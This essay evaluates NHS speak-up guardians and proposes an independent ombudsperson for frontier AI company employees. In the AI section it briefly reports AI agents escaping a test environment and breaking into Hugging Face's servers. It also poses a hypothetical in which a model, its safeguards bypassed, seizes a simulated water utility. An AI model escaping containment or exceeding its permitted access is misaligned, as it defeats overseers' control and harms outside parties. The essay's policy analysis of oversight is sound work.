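Guardians in England handled 27% more cases in 2023/24 than the year before. In its 2023/24 annual report, the National Guardian's Office treated the increase as evidence that the workforce values and trusts them. The same report also noted that the share of staff who felt secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice had fallen to a five-year low.

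The number of cases depends on how many people notice a problem and what share of them report it. If 1,000 people at a hospital notice something wrong and 10% go to the guardian, the guardian gets 100 cases. That number could rise to 150 because staff trust the guardian more and 15% report, or because the hospital gets worse and 1,500 people notice a problem while the share reporting stays at 10%. A falling count is just as ambiguous, because managers may have started to deal with concerns themselves or staff may have given up on reporting.

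The number of cases also depends on the number of guardians, which has grown from about 200 in 2017 to more than 1,500. Cases per guardian fell from roughly 35 in 2017/18 to 25 in 2024/25, but this ratio isn't a good measure of trust either, because many of the newer guardians work in hospices and general practices with few staff.

A survey could separate the two explanations by asking all staff whether they had seen something dangerous in the past year, whether they had told anyone, and what happened next. It would also pick up concerns that never reach an office. Järvinen and colleagues found studies in which staff struggled to raise concerns about "untouchable" colleagues, often doctors who brought in a lot of revenue. A guardian could therefore receive many reports but none about the hospital's most powerful surgeon.

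### Reports and lawsuits at American companies

The best large comparative study supports the view that a high case count is a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They measured how many reports employees filed, how much information each contained, and how often managers opened them.

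Companies that used their internal reporting systems more had fewer legal problems. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in total settlements, according to the researchers' summary on the website of NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline company that supplied the data. That increase is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six others do. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to outside authorities. If a high number of internal reports mainly reflected trouble at a company, one would expect more lawsuits and more outside reports.

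Stubben and Welch conclude that frequent reports are a sign that management is trying to deal with problems early. This is plausible, but the figures can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A well-run company may encourage its staff to speak up and also give them fewer reasons to sue. This explanation is more likely because the measure of use includes how often managers read the reports, and diligent managers probably do other things well too.

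The study is also of limited use for judging an intermediary office. The companies in it already used a reporting system, so it compares heavy use with light use rather than companies with and without a system. Unlike a guardian, a hotline does not press managers for an answer. Lawsuits are a poor measure of safety because patients may never find out that a pump gave them too much of a drug.

### What NHS staff expect when they speak up

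The NHS Staff Survey is more useful than case counts for judging the climate for speaking up in English hospitals, because it includes staff who have never met a guardian. In 2025, 766,285 people replied, 49% of those invited, according to the national briefing, *2025 NHS Staff Survey*.

Two of the NHS Staff Survey's statements concern clinical safety: "I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice" and "I am confident that my organisation would address my concern" (NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre, *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data*, 2025). The table shows how many staff agreed.

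| Year | Would feel secure | Confident of action |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 68% | 56% |
| 2022 | 71.9% | 56.7% |
| 2023 | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| 2024 | 71.5% | 56.8% |
| 2025 | 71.1% | 55.5% |

Both figures were higher for a time between 2015 and 2022. The share who felt secure reached 75% in 2021, and 60.6% were confident of action in 2020, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. MDDUS's *Fewer NHS staff witnessing mistakes* reported the 2015 figures, which come from the year before trusts had to appoint guardians.

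Staff feel slightly safer about raising a clinical concern than they did in 2015, but are no more confident that anyone will act on it. The gap between the share who feel safe and the share who expect action has grown from 12 percentage points to almost 16. This is disappointing for a role whose main task is to get concerns answered. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) reports that longer-serving staff are less confident about speaking up than newer colleagues. Longer-serving staff may have seen more concerns lead to no action.

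The survey also combines answers to the two clinical statements and two similar ones about speaking up on any subject into a score for raising concerns, from 0 to 10. The score fell from 6.45 in 2024 to 6.37 in 2025, which the National Guardian's Office called a five-year low. The Office's *What does the Staff Survey tell us about speaking up* explains that the score has existed only since 2021, so 6.37 is also the lowest on record.

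However, a drop of 0.08 makes little practical difference unless it continues, although with so many replies it is unlikely to be chance. NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026) counts two of the survey's 21 sub-scores as having worsened that year, and raising concerns is not one of them.

### Are the years comparable?

The wording of the first statement has stayed the same. ebmgt's research website, *NHS Staff Surveys studies*, dates it to 2014, when it replaced a yes-or-no question about whether staff would feel safe, so earlier figures do not belong in the same series. The survey's organisers changed three questions in 2025, but none of the four about speaking up. There is less direct evidence that the second statement's wording has stayed the same, though MDDUS describes the 2015 version in much the same terms.

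Other differences make small changes hard to interpret. NHS England's *The 2015 NHS Staff Survey in England* (2016) reports about 299,000 replies and a response rate of 41%, so the people who answered may have differed from those who answered in 2025. NHS England also announced corrections to some of the national figures a month after publication. The organisers recalculate earlier results when needed for fair comparison, and reports give slightly different figures for the same year. For 2023, National Health Executive's *Patient safety* gives 71.3% and 56.8%, while later reports give 71.5% and 56.9%. The half-point difference in confidence between 2015 and 2025 is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the fall from 75% to 71.9% between 2021 and 2022 is large enough to take seriously.

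### Why the trend cannot show what guardians achieved

Whether these figures show a rise or a fall depends on the starting year. The measure of how secure staff feel raising clinical concerns was 3.5 points higher in 2023 than in 2015, but 3.5 points lower than in 2021. The UK government's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), by Dr Penny Dash, described the change since 2015 as a "small increase", using figures from the National Guardian's Office itself.

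Measuring confidence from either starting year cannot show what effect guardians had. Every trust had to have one from October 2016, so there were no trusts without guardians to compare against. Guardians may have raised confidence, prevented a steeper fall or made no difference.

Much else happened in those years, including a pandemic. The share of staff who thought their organisation had enough people for them to do their job properly fell from 38% in 2020 to 34% in 2024, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS* (2025). A nurse on an understaffed ward may reasonably doubt that anyone will have time to deal with her concern, however good the guardian is. Yet the share who often or always felt burnt out also fell, from 34% in 2021 to 30% in 2024, so exhaustion doesn't obviously explain the lower confidence.

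Guardians also see too few people to move a national average much. They handled about 32,000 cases in 2023/24, when the NHS had more than 1.4 million staff. Even if each case came from a different NHS employee and all of them went from doubting the organisation to trusting it, the national figure would rise by only about two percentage points. Guardians could have a larger effect if colleagues heard about the good results, but the survey has no question about how people formed their opinions.

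Confidence at ambulance trusts held steady in 2025 while it fell elsewhere in the health service. The National Guardian's Office credited the trusts' improvement work, but the survey does not show whether confidence would have fallen without it.

### Would people speak up again?

Guardians ask the people they have helped whether they would speak up again. Between April and September 2025 they recorded 18,113 cases and received 5,304 replies, 3,929 of them "yes". The National Guardian's Office reported this as 74.1% and took it as a sign of "sustained confidence" in the process.

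That percentage describes the people who replied. If each reply belongs to one of these cases, 12,809 cases have no reply. The share of all cases in which the person would speak up again is then

(3,929 + 12,809 × *p*) ÷ 18,113

where *p* is the unknown share of non-repliers who would say yes.

| Non-repliers who would speak up again | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| Half | 57.1% |
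| The same share as those who replied | 74.1% |
| All | 92.4% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the figures alone do not rule them out. The 74.1% figure would be too high if people who had a bad experience avoided further contact with the guardian, and too low if satisfied people were too busy to reply. Another 2,217 cases were anonymous, so the guardian may have had no way to ask for feedback. Guardians also often ask for feedback on their own help, so some people may be too polite to answer honestly.

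Even the range from 22% to 92% is approximate, because replies and cases may not match one to one. A reply received in May could concern a case from February. One person can also have two cases, for example if the technician reports the pumps and later reports that she has suffered for speaking up.

Someone other than the guardian could reduce the uncertainty cheaply by telephoning a random sample of non-repliers. If 500 were called and 400 answered, the gap between the lowest and highest possible figures would shrink from about 71 percentage points to about 14, with a sampling error of roughly three points either way. It would also help to ask whether the hospital had dealt with the danger, because the technician might be willing to speak up again because the guardian was kind to her, even if the pumps were still on the wards.

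### Why 2.6% and nine in ten can both be right

In the same six months, guardians recorded detriment in 475 cases, or 2.6%. In the Netherlands, about nine in ten people the Whistleblowers Authority advises on whistleblowing cases say they have suffered detriment. These figures do not show that Dutch employers retaliate 35 times as often.

The two bodies hear from different people. An English guardian hears from anyone with any concern, including a porter who only wants advice about a rude colleague. An employee is more likely to call a national authority after things have gone badly at work. Suppose 1,000 people speak up and 50 of them suffer for it. If 36 of those 50 call the authority, and only four of the other 950 do, the authority will find detriment in 90% of its cases, even though the true rate is 5%.

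Guardians can record a case before anyone has had time to retaliate, whereas the employer has often had months to react by the time someone asks a national authority for help. But if an employee doesn't contact the guardian again, the guardian may never learn that she later lost her job.

The two figures also cover different groups of cases, though both rely largely on what people believe has happened to them. Rooijendijk applies the Dutch figure to everyone who seeks advice, while the title of the Authority's announcement applies it to whistleblowers. The figure would mean about 627 of the 697 people who asked for advice in 2025 on Rooijendijk's reading, or about 37 people if it covers only the 41 requests that advisers classed as whistleblowing.

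The rate of detriment recorded by guardians in England has fallen from 4% in 2023/24, but retaliation may not have become less common. The National Guardian's Office introduced a new records system in April 2025, which may have changed how guardians record detriment, and people may also have stopped telling guardians about retaliation. Employers could measure detriment better by monitoring employees' records for a year or more after they speak up, as one UK bank did, and comparing them with those of similar colleagues. Somebody outside line management should do this so that the check does not reveal who spoke up.

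### What the research has not tested

Järvinen and colleagues searched five databases for studies of how healthcare organisations handle whistleblowing and updated the search in January 2026. They chose 14 studies, published between 2007 and 2023, from 279 records. Speak-up guardians took part in four of them. Eleven of the 14 got full marks for quality, which means that the researchers carried out their chosen kind of study well. But a well-conducted interview can explain why a nurse kept quiet without showing whether a guardian would have persuaded her to speak up.

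None of the 14 studies was a randomised trial or a quasi-experiment, in which researchers compare similar groups without assigning them at random. The reviewers therefore call for studies that follow organisations over time and test specific changes. They may have missed some studies, because they searched only for work in English and only one researcher ran the search. Even so, the lack of trials among the studies they found suggests that hospitals have adopted these arrangements with very little evidence of their effects.

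The studies are still useful for designing an office. They repeatedly connect poor results with hostile managers, unclear procedures and fear, and several found that formal procedures discouraged people with vague worries. These findings make it reasonable to train managers and let staff talk informally before they file a report, but they do not show how many more dangers a hospital would fix as a result.

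### A study that could show an effect

Researchers could learn much more if hospitals opened these offices at different times. For example, they could recruit 60 hospitals without an office, survey all their staff, and then draw lots to decide which 20 would open one in each of the next three years.

After the first year, evaluators would compare the hospitals that had an office with those still waiting for one. If confidence that the hospital would act rose from 56% to 61% in hospitals with an office, and from 56% to 59% in the others, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of only the hospitals with an office would have put the effect at five. Comparisons using the later groups would show whether the result held in other years.

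A baseline is essential because hospitals start from very different positions. HSJ reported that, before guardians existed, the share of staff who were confident that action would be taken ranged from 37% to 73% among acute hospital trusts. Each hospital therefore needs to be compared with its own past as well as with other hospitals. The Dutch evaluators could not compare retaliation before and after the law changed because nobody had measured it beforehand.

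Drawing lots to decide when each hospital starts matters because hospitals that choose for themselves may differ from the rest. A hospital with good leaders might volunteer first and would probably have improved anyway. Another might appoint a guardian after a scandal, when its survey results were unusually bad and likely to recover. A study of trusts that switched from their own guardian to an outside company would have the same problem, but it would still be better evidence than a national trend.

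In a trial of speak-up guardians, the hospitals would have to introduce much the same role. Jones and colleagues found that English guardians did such different jobs that an average effect would be hard to interpret. Researchers could set a minimum number of hours for each guardian, guarantee access to the chief executive, and check whether hospitals kept to these terms.

Researchers should measure all four outcomes in every hospital, including those still waiting for an office. They could take a random sample of concerns from managers, incident reports and guardians, and have experts who did not know which hospitals had an office judge whether each concern got a proper answer. For justified concerns, they could count the days until the danger was gone. In the technician's hospital, the count would end on the day the last fast pump left the wards.

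Deaths and serious injuries would be a less useful measure, even though preventing them is the goal. The Dash review estimates that about 3,000 of the NHS's 600 million patient contacts a year lead to a safety investigation, or one in 200,000. With such small numbers, a trial could easily miss a real improvement. The number of investigations might rise at first if staff reported more.

English trusts can no longer use this trial to test the effect of having guardians, because they all have them. But they could test improvements in the same way, for example by giving guardians more protected hours or a right to a written answer within 20 working days. If trusts introduced the change in random order over three years, the annual staff survey would supply much of the data at little extra cost.

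## An independent ombudsperson for frontier AI employees

No frontier AI company appears to have appointed an independent ombudsperson. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind who think a model is dangerous can use their company's own reporting channel, contact a public authority or ask a charity for advice. Since 2024 several people have proposed more independent routes. Such a route might have helped in a dispute over dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026.

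### What employees can use now

OpenAI's channel is the most useful to examine because *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), ranked the company's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI, a non-profit that helps AI employees raise concerns, had given OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice.

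OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation and lets people report anonymously through an "Integrity Line". The compliance team runs the line and can exchange messages with people who report without learning their identities. Employees may also go to a public authority at any time without telling the company. They may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. OpenAI (2026) justified this limit partly by national security when it published the policy.

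The policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes breaking the law or intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that a model could cause harm. The compliance team discusses it with experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then escalate the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

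OpenAI does not regard this second process as a formal investigation. The process has no fixed deadline and no stated check for conflicts of interest, so the compliance team might consult an expert who helped make the disputed decision. The employee learns when the review has ended but has no right to an independent panel or an appeal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its dissenting staff both.

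The board committee could be a powerful body to hear employees' concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that state regulators made oversight by Zico Kolter, who leads OpenAI's safety panel, a key part of the agreements that let the company restructure. Paul Christiano, a researcher who studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and called the committee's responsibility "more important and more challenging than ever". But under the policy, the compliance team decides whether a concern reaches the committee.

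Outside criticism seems to have improved OpenAI's speak-up arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company's safety framework 25% for speak-up culture because it referred to the policy without guaranteeing anonymity or freedom from retaliation. The following month, OpenAI published its revised policy, which promises both. But the anonymous line had existed since April 2024, so the low score partly reflected what the company had written in its framework.

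Anthropic took a narrower approach in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the officer responsible for it, and the company promised a way to take reports about that officer to the board. AIWI wants every frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, which would let an engineer with two job offers compare the two companies' policies. It argues that these documents contain no trade secrets.

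California's SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law, requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for serious safety concerns. The law is mainly about catastrophic risks. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarises these as foreseeable risks that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The law also lists the ways the harm must come about. Ganz and Koch would drop this list, because a new kind of model might cause a disaster in a way nobody had thought to list.

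In Europe, an employee can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. Its reporting channel was the first in the world to specialise in AI, according to Ganz and Koch, who both advised on it and so are not neutral about its merits.

An employee who is not ready to report can ask AIWI for help. AIWI refers people to lawyers, some of whom work for free, and gives grants for legal defence. Its Third Opinion service lets an employee anonymously ask questions of technical experts whom AIWI and the employee choose together. Because the questions must not reveal confidential information, an expert can say whether a certain kind of test result would be alarming but cannot look at the result itself.

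### The departures of 2026

In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them.

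In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the incident contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of disaster. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) named him as Jacob Coxon and quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

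David Robinson left OpenAI around the start of October because he thought it was not showing "the level of care" that AI needed, according to LampLighter's news digest *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

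These two resignations are weak evidence of demand for an ombudsperson. Both men objected to how their companies, or the whole industry, were developing AI. An ombudsperson could have taken their arguments to a board, but could not have settled whether anyone should build such systems.

The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers is more relevant. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

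Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was losing his position because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said her alleged offence was opening an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to revoke it.

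OpenAI disputes this account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also claimed a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specifics. OpenAI told NPR that the violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluator.

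Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel records private, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. An independent office could have examined the evidence in confidence and told both sides whether the evidence supported the company's decision.

Such an office might also have helped before the dismissals. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". They asked it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. An ombudsperson could have asked the company to state in writing what Korbak could tell METR, and he could have relied on that answer later. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations in an internal memo, which also stated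 that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

The letter warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, but no published survey has measured it. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a public call to slow down development of the most advanced AI, so many were willing to disagree openly then. An anonymous staff survey would show how many still are.

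### Who has proposed what

The most influential proposal came from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, who published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024). They asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies to stop punishing criticism and to support open debate.

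The letter offered companies a bargain in which employees would use an adequate process, once one existed, before going public. Until then, it said, they should remain free to raise their concerns publicly, while avoiding unnecessary release of confidential information. A company that wants to keep disputes out of the newspapers therefore has its own reason to build a process that employees trust.

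Saunders, one of the signatories, suggested in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that a report should go to every board member, a suitable regulator and a technical expert at a government body at the same time, so that no single recipient could suppress it. His example of a bad system is a phone line to one board member who can see who is calling and can keep embarrassing concerns quiet.

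The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a less formal option in *Why we need an AI safety hotline* (MIT Technology Review, 2024). Employees could describe a worry in confidence to an expert and get a quick opinion on whether it was serious. AIWI's Third Opinion now offers a similar service.

More recent plans would build on existing structures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside a company take a serious finding to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. Ganz and Koch want a company's anonymous channel to be independent of executives and lawyers, preferably under the board's control.

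| Proposal | Who hears the concern | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues | Board, regulators and an independent organisation | Employees may go public if the process fails |
| Saunders | The same three, simultaneously | The company has 30 days to respond |
| Frazier | An outside expert | The employee decides what to do |
| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | A senior safety employee first | Unresolved findings go to an oversight body, then the government |
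| Ganz and Koch | An internal channel, ideally under the board | Monthly updates to the employee, quarterly reports to directors |

None of these is a traditional ombuds office, which would be little use to an engineer who needs somebody to investigate a test. AI employees seem to lack something closer to an English speak-up guardian with a technical staff, who could check the facts and press the company for an answer.

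### Choices in designing the office

The first choice is whether each company has its own ombudsperson or the industry shares one. A company's own office would know its systems and could get quick access to its test records. A shared office, like the CIRAS service for British rail workers, would be harder for any one company to close. It could also notice if engineers at several companies were worried about the same shortcut. But its staff would see the secrets of direct competitors, so companies might give it less access. One compromise is a shared organisation with a separate team for each company and rules that keep the teams' files apart.

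The AI companies will probably have to fund the office. A charity could pay for advice, but would struggle to match the companies' salaries for a team of investigators. If each company paid a fixed share several years in advance, none could punish the office by withholding next year's budget. A company could also be required to get a regulator's agreement before dismissing the office it pays for, as at the Millstone nuclear plant.

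Technical staff matter more to this office than to a hospital's, which can borrow someone to measure a pump. OpenAI's policy calls resolving a safety concern "a high context endeavor", meaning that a person needs to know a lot about the model and earlier decisions. The office would need a few experienced engineers of its own, and specialists it could call on for subjects such as biological weapons. It would also have to bar them from reviewing work they had helped with at a previous employer, which will be hard because people in the field often change companies.

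The other choices depend on what the office can access. It needs to read test logs, drafts and release decisions, and to run its own tests on unreleased models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, so a company can give outsiders this kind of access when it wants to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea. But the company can change its mind. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that under a voluntary system a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". A contract could reduce this problem by letting the office open files without asking, and by requiring it to report any refusal to the board.

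The deadline for answering a concern should depend on how soon the harm could occur. Saunders suggests 30 days, and the EU's whistleblowing directive allows employers about three months. Both are reasonable for a complaint about how a team keeps records, but a concern about a model due for release next week needs an answer before the release.

The office would also need a way to act when a company's answer is inadequate, such as referring the matter to a public authority or publishing a statement. Saunders thinks an independent organisation could tell the public, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns about an issue and thought the company was acting irresponsibly. This would put pressure on the company while protecting its secrets. But the company would find it hard to answer such a vague accusation, so the office should first give the board its full reasons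 and a short time to respond.

### A missing test result

Suppose an engineer tests whether a new model can attack computer networks. She gets around its safeguards, and the model takes control of a simulated water utility in 9 of 50 attempts. Ten days before the planned release, she reads a draft of the company's public safety report. The draft omits her result and says testers found no ability to attack infrastructure. Only six people know about the result.

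The company's conduct may be legal. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a similar case in which a company ignores dangerous results from a cyberattack test and misrepresents them in public. They consider it highly uncertain whether this would break the law. California has since passed SB 53, which might cover part of such a case, but the engineer would need a lawyer to tell her whether it does.

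She goes to the ombudsperson on the first day. The ombudsperson explains that the conversation counts as a report to the office, which could learn her name, and that she remains free to contact a public authority. The ombudsperson asks which version of the model she tested, how she got around the safeguards and which sentence in the draft she thinks is wrong. She says where the logs are but does not copy them. Leaving the logs in place protects her from an accusation of mishandling confidential information, the ground on which OpenAI dismissed its three researchers.

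On the second day, the ombudsperson asks for the records of every cyber test on the model, without mentioning water utilities, and tells the company not to delete any. The office's engineers compare the records with the draft and find the result missing from it. The omission could have an innocent explanation. The simulated utility might have had a password left in its files, which would make the test meaningless. The engineer might have tested an early version that the company never meant to release.

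The office's engineers check the simulation and repeat the test on the version due for release. The model succeeds in 8 of 50 attempts, or 16%. With so few attempts, the true rate could reasonably be from about 8% to 29%, so the result is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is, but it clearly contradicts the sentence in the draft.

On the fifth day, the ombudsperson asks the head of the safety team why the report omits the result. The head replies that the team thought the test unrealistic because the engineer had removed safeguards that ordinary users would face. This is a serious argument, since few customers could get the same result if the safeguards work. But readers of the report can judge the argument only if they know about the test.

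The ombudsperson does not need to decide whether the model is safe. On the sixth day, they send the board's safety committee a short finding that the report is incomplete, along with the head's explanation. They ask whether the people who approved the release knew about the result, whether the company will correct the report, and whether the release should wait for a test of the safeguards. The committee has to answer in writing before the release.

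The committee might reply on the ninth day that the executives had not seen the result, that the report will now include it, and that the release will wait two weeks. The engineer sees the reply and can point out any mistakes. She may still think two weeks is too short, but the dispute is then about how much risk to accept, and the board has made its decision knowing the facts.

If the committee refuses to answer, the ombudsperson refers the case to an outside authority. OpenAI's policy lists the California attorney general's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues, and the EU AI Office is another option if the company will offer the model in Europe. The ombudsperson tells the engineer about the referral so that she can get her own lawyer and decide whether to report separately. Over the following year, the ombudsperson also compares her pay, shares and assignments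 with those of her colleagues.

OpenAI's existing channel could produce the same result if the compliance team found the logs in a day and took them to the board committee the next, but the engineer could not count on that. If she said that somebody had deliberately broken a safety policy, the team would open a misconduct investigation and give her an update within 30 days, which could be as late as three weeks after the release. If she said only that the report understated a danger, the team would have no deadline and could conclude that the right people had already decided the matter.

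### Objections to an ombudsperson

An ombudsperson who depends on a company may start to protect it. They will probably like the people they work with, and may own shares or hope for a job at the company. Companies can remove some of these temptations by forbidding the ombudsperson to own shares and appointing them for a single fixed term. They could also give up the power to dismiss the ombudsperson unilaterally, although a company can usually reverse a voluntary commitment. An agreement with a regulator would be harder to reverse. State regulators have already tied OpenAI's structure to Kolter's oversight, and could seek a similar commitment about an ombudsperson.

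An ombuds office captured by the company could be worse than none, because employees might take concerns there instead of to a regulator, and the public might assume that somebody was checking the company's safety reports. The best defence is to publish figures that could embarrass the company, such as how many concerns missed their deadline, how often the company refused access and how many times the board rejected a finding. If the company denies the office the access it needs, the office should stop work and say so publicly. Employees would be better off without an office whose founding agreement does not allow this.

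The objection about delay is stronger in AI than in most industries because companies release new models so often. An extra step could take up days in which an engineer might have warned somebody else, but only if she has to wait for the ombudsperson before doing so. OpenAI already lets employees go to a public authority whenever they like, and an ombudsperson should not remove that right. *A Right to Warn* would have employees use a good internal process before going public, which makes a short deadline more important. An employee who sees an immediate danger should be able to report it everywhere at once, as Saunders proposed.

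Companies will also worry about secrets. A competitor could learn from a test log how the company trains its models, and a criminal could learn how to attack a water utility. The office should not collect such files, because holding them for several companies would make it an attractive target for spies. Its engineers could instead read the logs on the company's own secure computers and take away only a written finding. They could report to the board that the model had succeeded in 8 of 50 attempts, but not how it did so. In a referral to a public authority, the office could list the files to ask for, though the authority would then need secure systems and people who could understand the files.

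Six people knew about the missing test, so withholding the engineer's name protects her very little. Her manager could rule out himself and the two people who wrote the report, leaving three suspects. Asking for every cyber test hides which result she reported, but still reveals that somebody has complained.

The office could hide this too by auditing some safety reports at random. Suppose that it audits every report that attracts a complaint, along with a random share of the others. If *c* is the share of reports that attract a complaint and *r* is the share of the rest that the office audits, the chance that a given audit followed a complaint is

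*c* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*)

Suppose one report in ten attracts a complaint. If the office audits only those reports, a manager who hears of an audit knows that somebody complained. If the office also audits a random 30% of the others, the chance that an audited report attracted a complaint falls to 27%. If six people could have complained and all seem equally likely to have done so, the chance that any one of them did falls from about 17% to about 4.5%. Random audits might also find omissions that nobody reported.

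This protection creates much more work, because the office would audit 37 of every hundred reports instead of ten. It also fails if the engineer has already argued about the test in a meeting. In that case, the ombudsperson should tell her that her colleagues will guess she made the report. She might be safer reporting openly, because if the company later changed her job, it could not deny having known about her concern.

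### Would stronger legal protection do more?

People with limited time and political influence might do better to push for a legal ban on retaliation than for an ombudsperson. An ombudsperson can ask a company not to punish an engineer, but a court can order the company to compensate her if it does. A ban would also cover companies that would never appoint an ombudsperson. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* points out that such a ban places almost no burden on a company, which does not have to delay a product or set up a new procedure to comply.

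Existing law leaves large gaps in whistleblower protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that American protections are generally weaker in the private sector, where most frontier models come from. Many laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. Raising dangers is also part of safety researchers' normal work, so an employer might argue that they were doing their job and not blowing the whistle.

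The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps for the whole United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in 2025 with support from both parties, but it had not become law by the summer of 2026. It would protect employees who report AI-related violations of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee would have to show only that her report contributed to her punishment. If she won, she could get her job back and twice the pay she had lost. The company could not use a contract to make her give up these rights.

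Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list several weaknesses. The bill would not clearly protect the equity that makes up much of an AI employee's pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. An engineer on that pay who lost her job might lose roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity alone. The bill also does nothing for foreign employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their job. It leaves out most staff of independent evaluation organisations such as METR, because they do not work for the companies they evaluate.

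Another weakness of the bill is that it protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues fear that a company could cite any response, however superficial, to argue that the employee has no protection. A weak ombuds office would make this easier, because the company could present the office's review as its response. The bill also protects internal reports to a supervisor or to an employee with authority to investigate or stop the misconduct, but an outside ombudsperson is not an employee, and a neutral one may have no such authority. Unless Congress changes the wording, an engineer who tells only the ombudsperson about the missing test might not have made a protected report.

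Supporters of the bill disagree about whether it should protect employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues want it to do so when other routes have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. Ganz and Koch, who both also worked on that document, advised in the same month against protecting public disclosure in American AI laws because it would be unprecedented there. A bill without this protection may be easier to pass, but it would leave an engineer unprotected if she went to the press after the authorities had ignored her.

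The case for putting the law first also depends on whether Congress will act. Whistleblower protection has been less controversial than other AI regulation, even among people in the industry who usually oppose regulation, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. That is encouraging, but the bill had been in Congress for more than a year by the time Gitau and colleagues published their amendments. A company could appoint an ombudsperson at its next board meeting, without waiting for Congress.

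Even a strong law might not help the engineer until customers had been using the model for two years. Ganz and Koch recognise that protecting employees is of little use without an agency that can act on their reports. They want the authorities that receive reports to have technical experts, and they want investigators to give the employee substantive feedback by a fixed date. An authority like that would do much of the ombudsperson's work from outside the company, with powers no ombudsperson would have.

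Some evidence suggests that legal protection encourages people to disclose information. Bullock and Arnold note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Those whistleblowers could hope for a financial reward as well as protection from retaliation, and they reported breaches of well-established rules. An engineer who reports a missing test result would have no such reward under the AI bill, and may have no established rule to cite.

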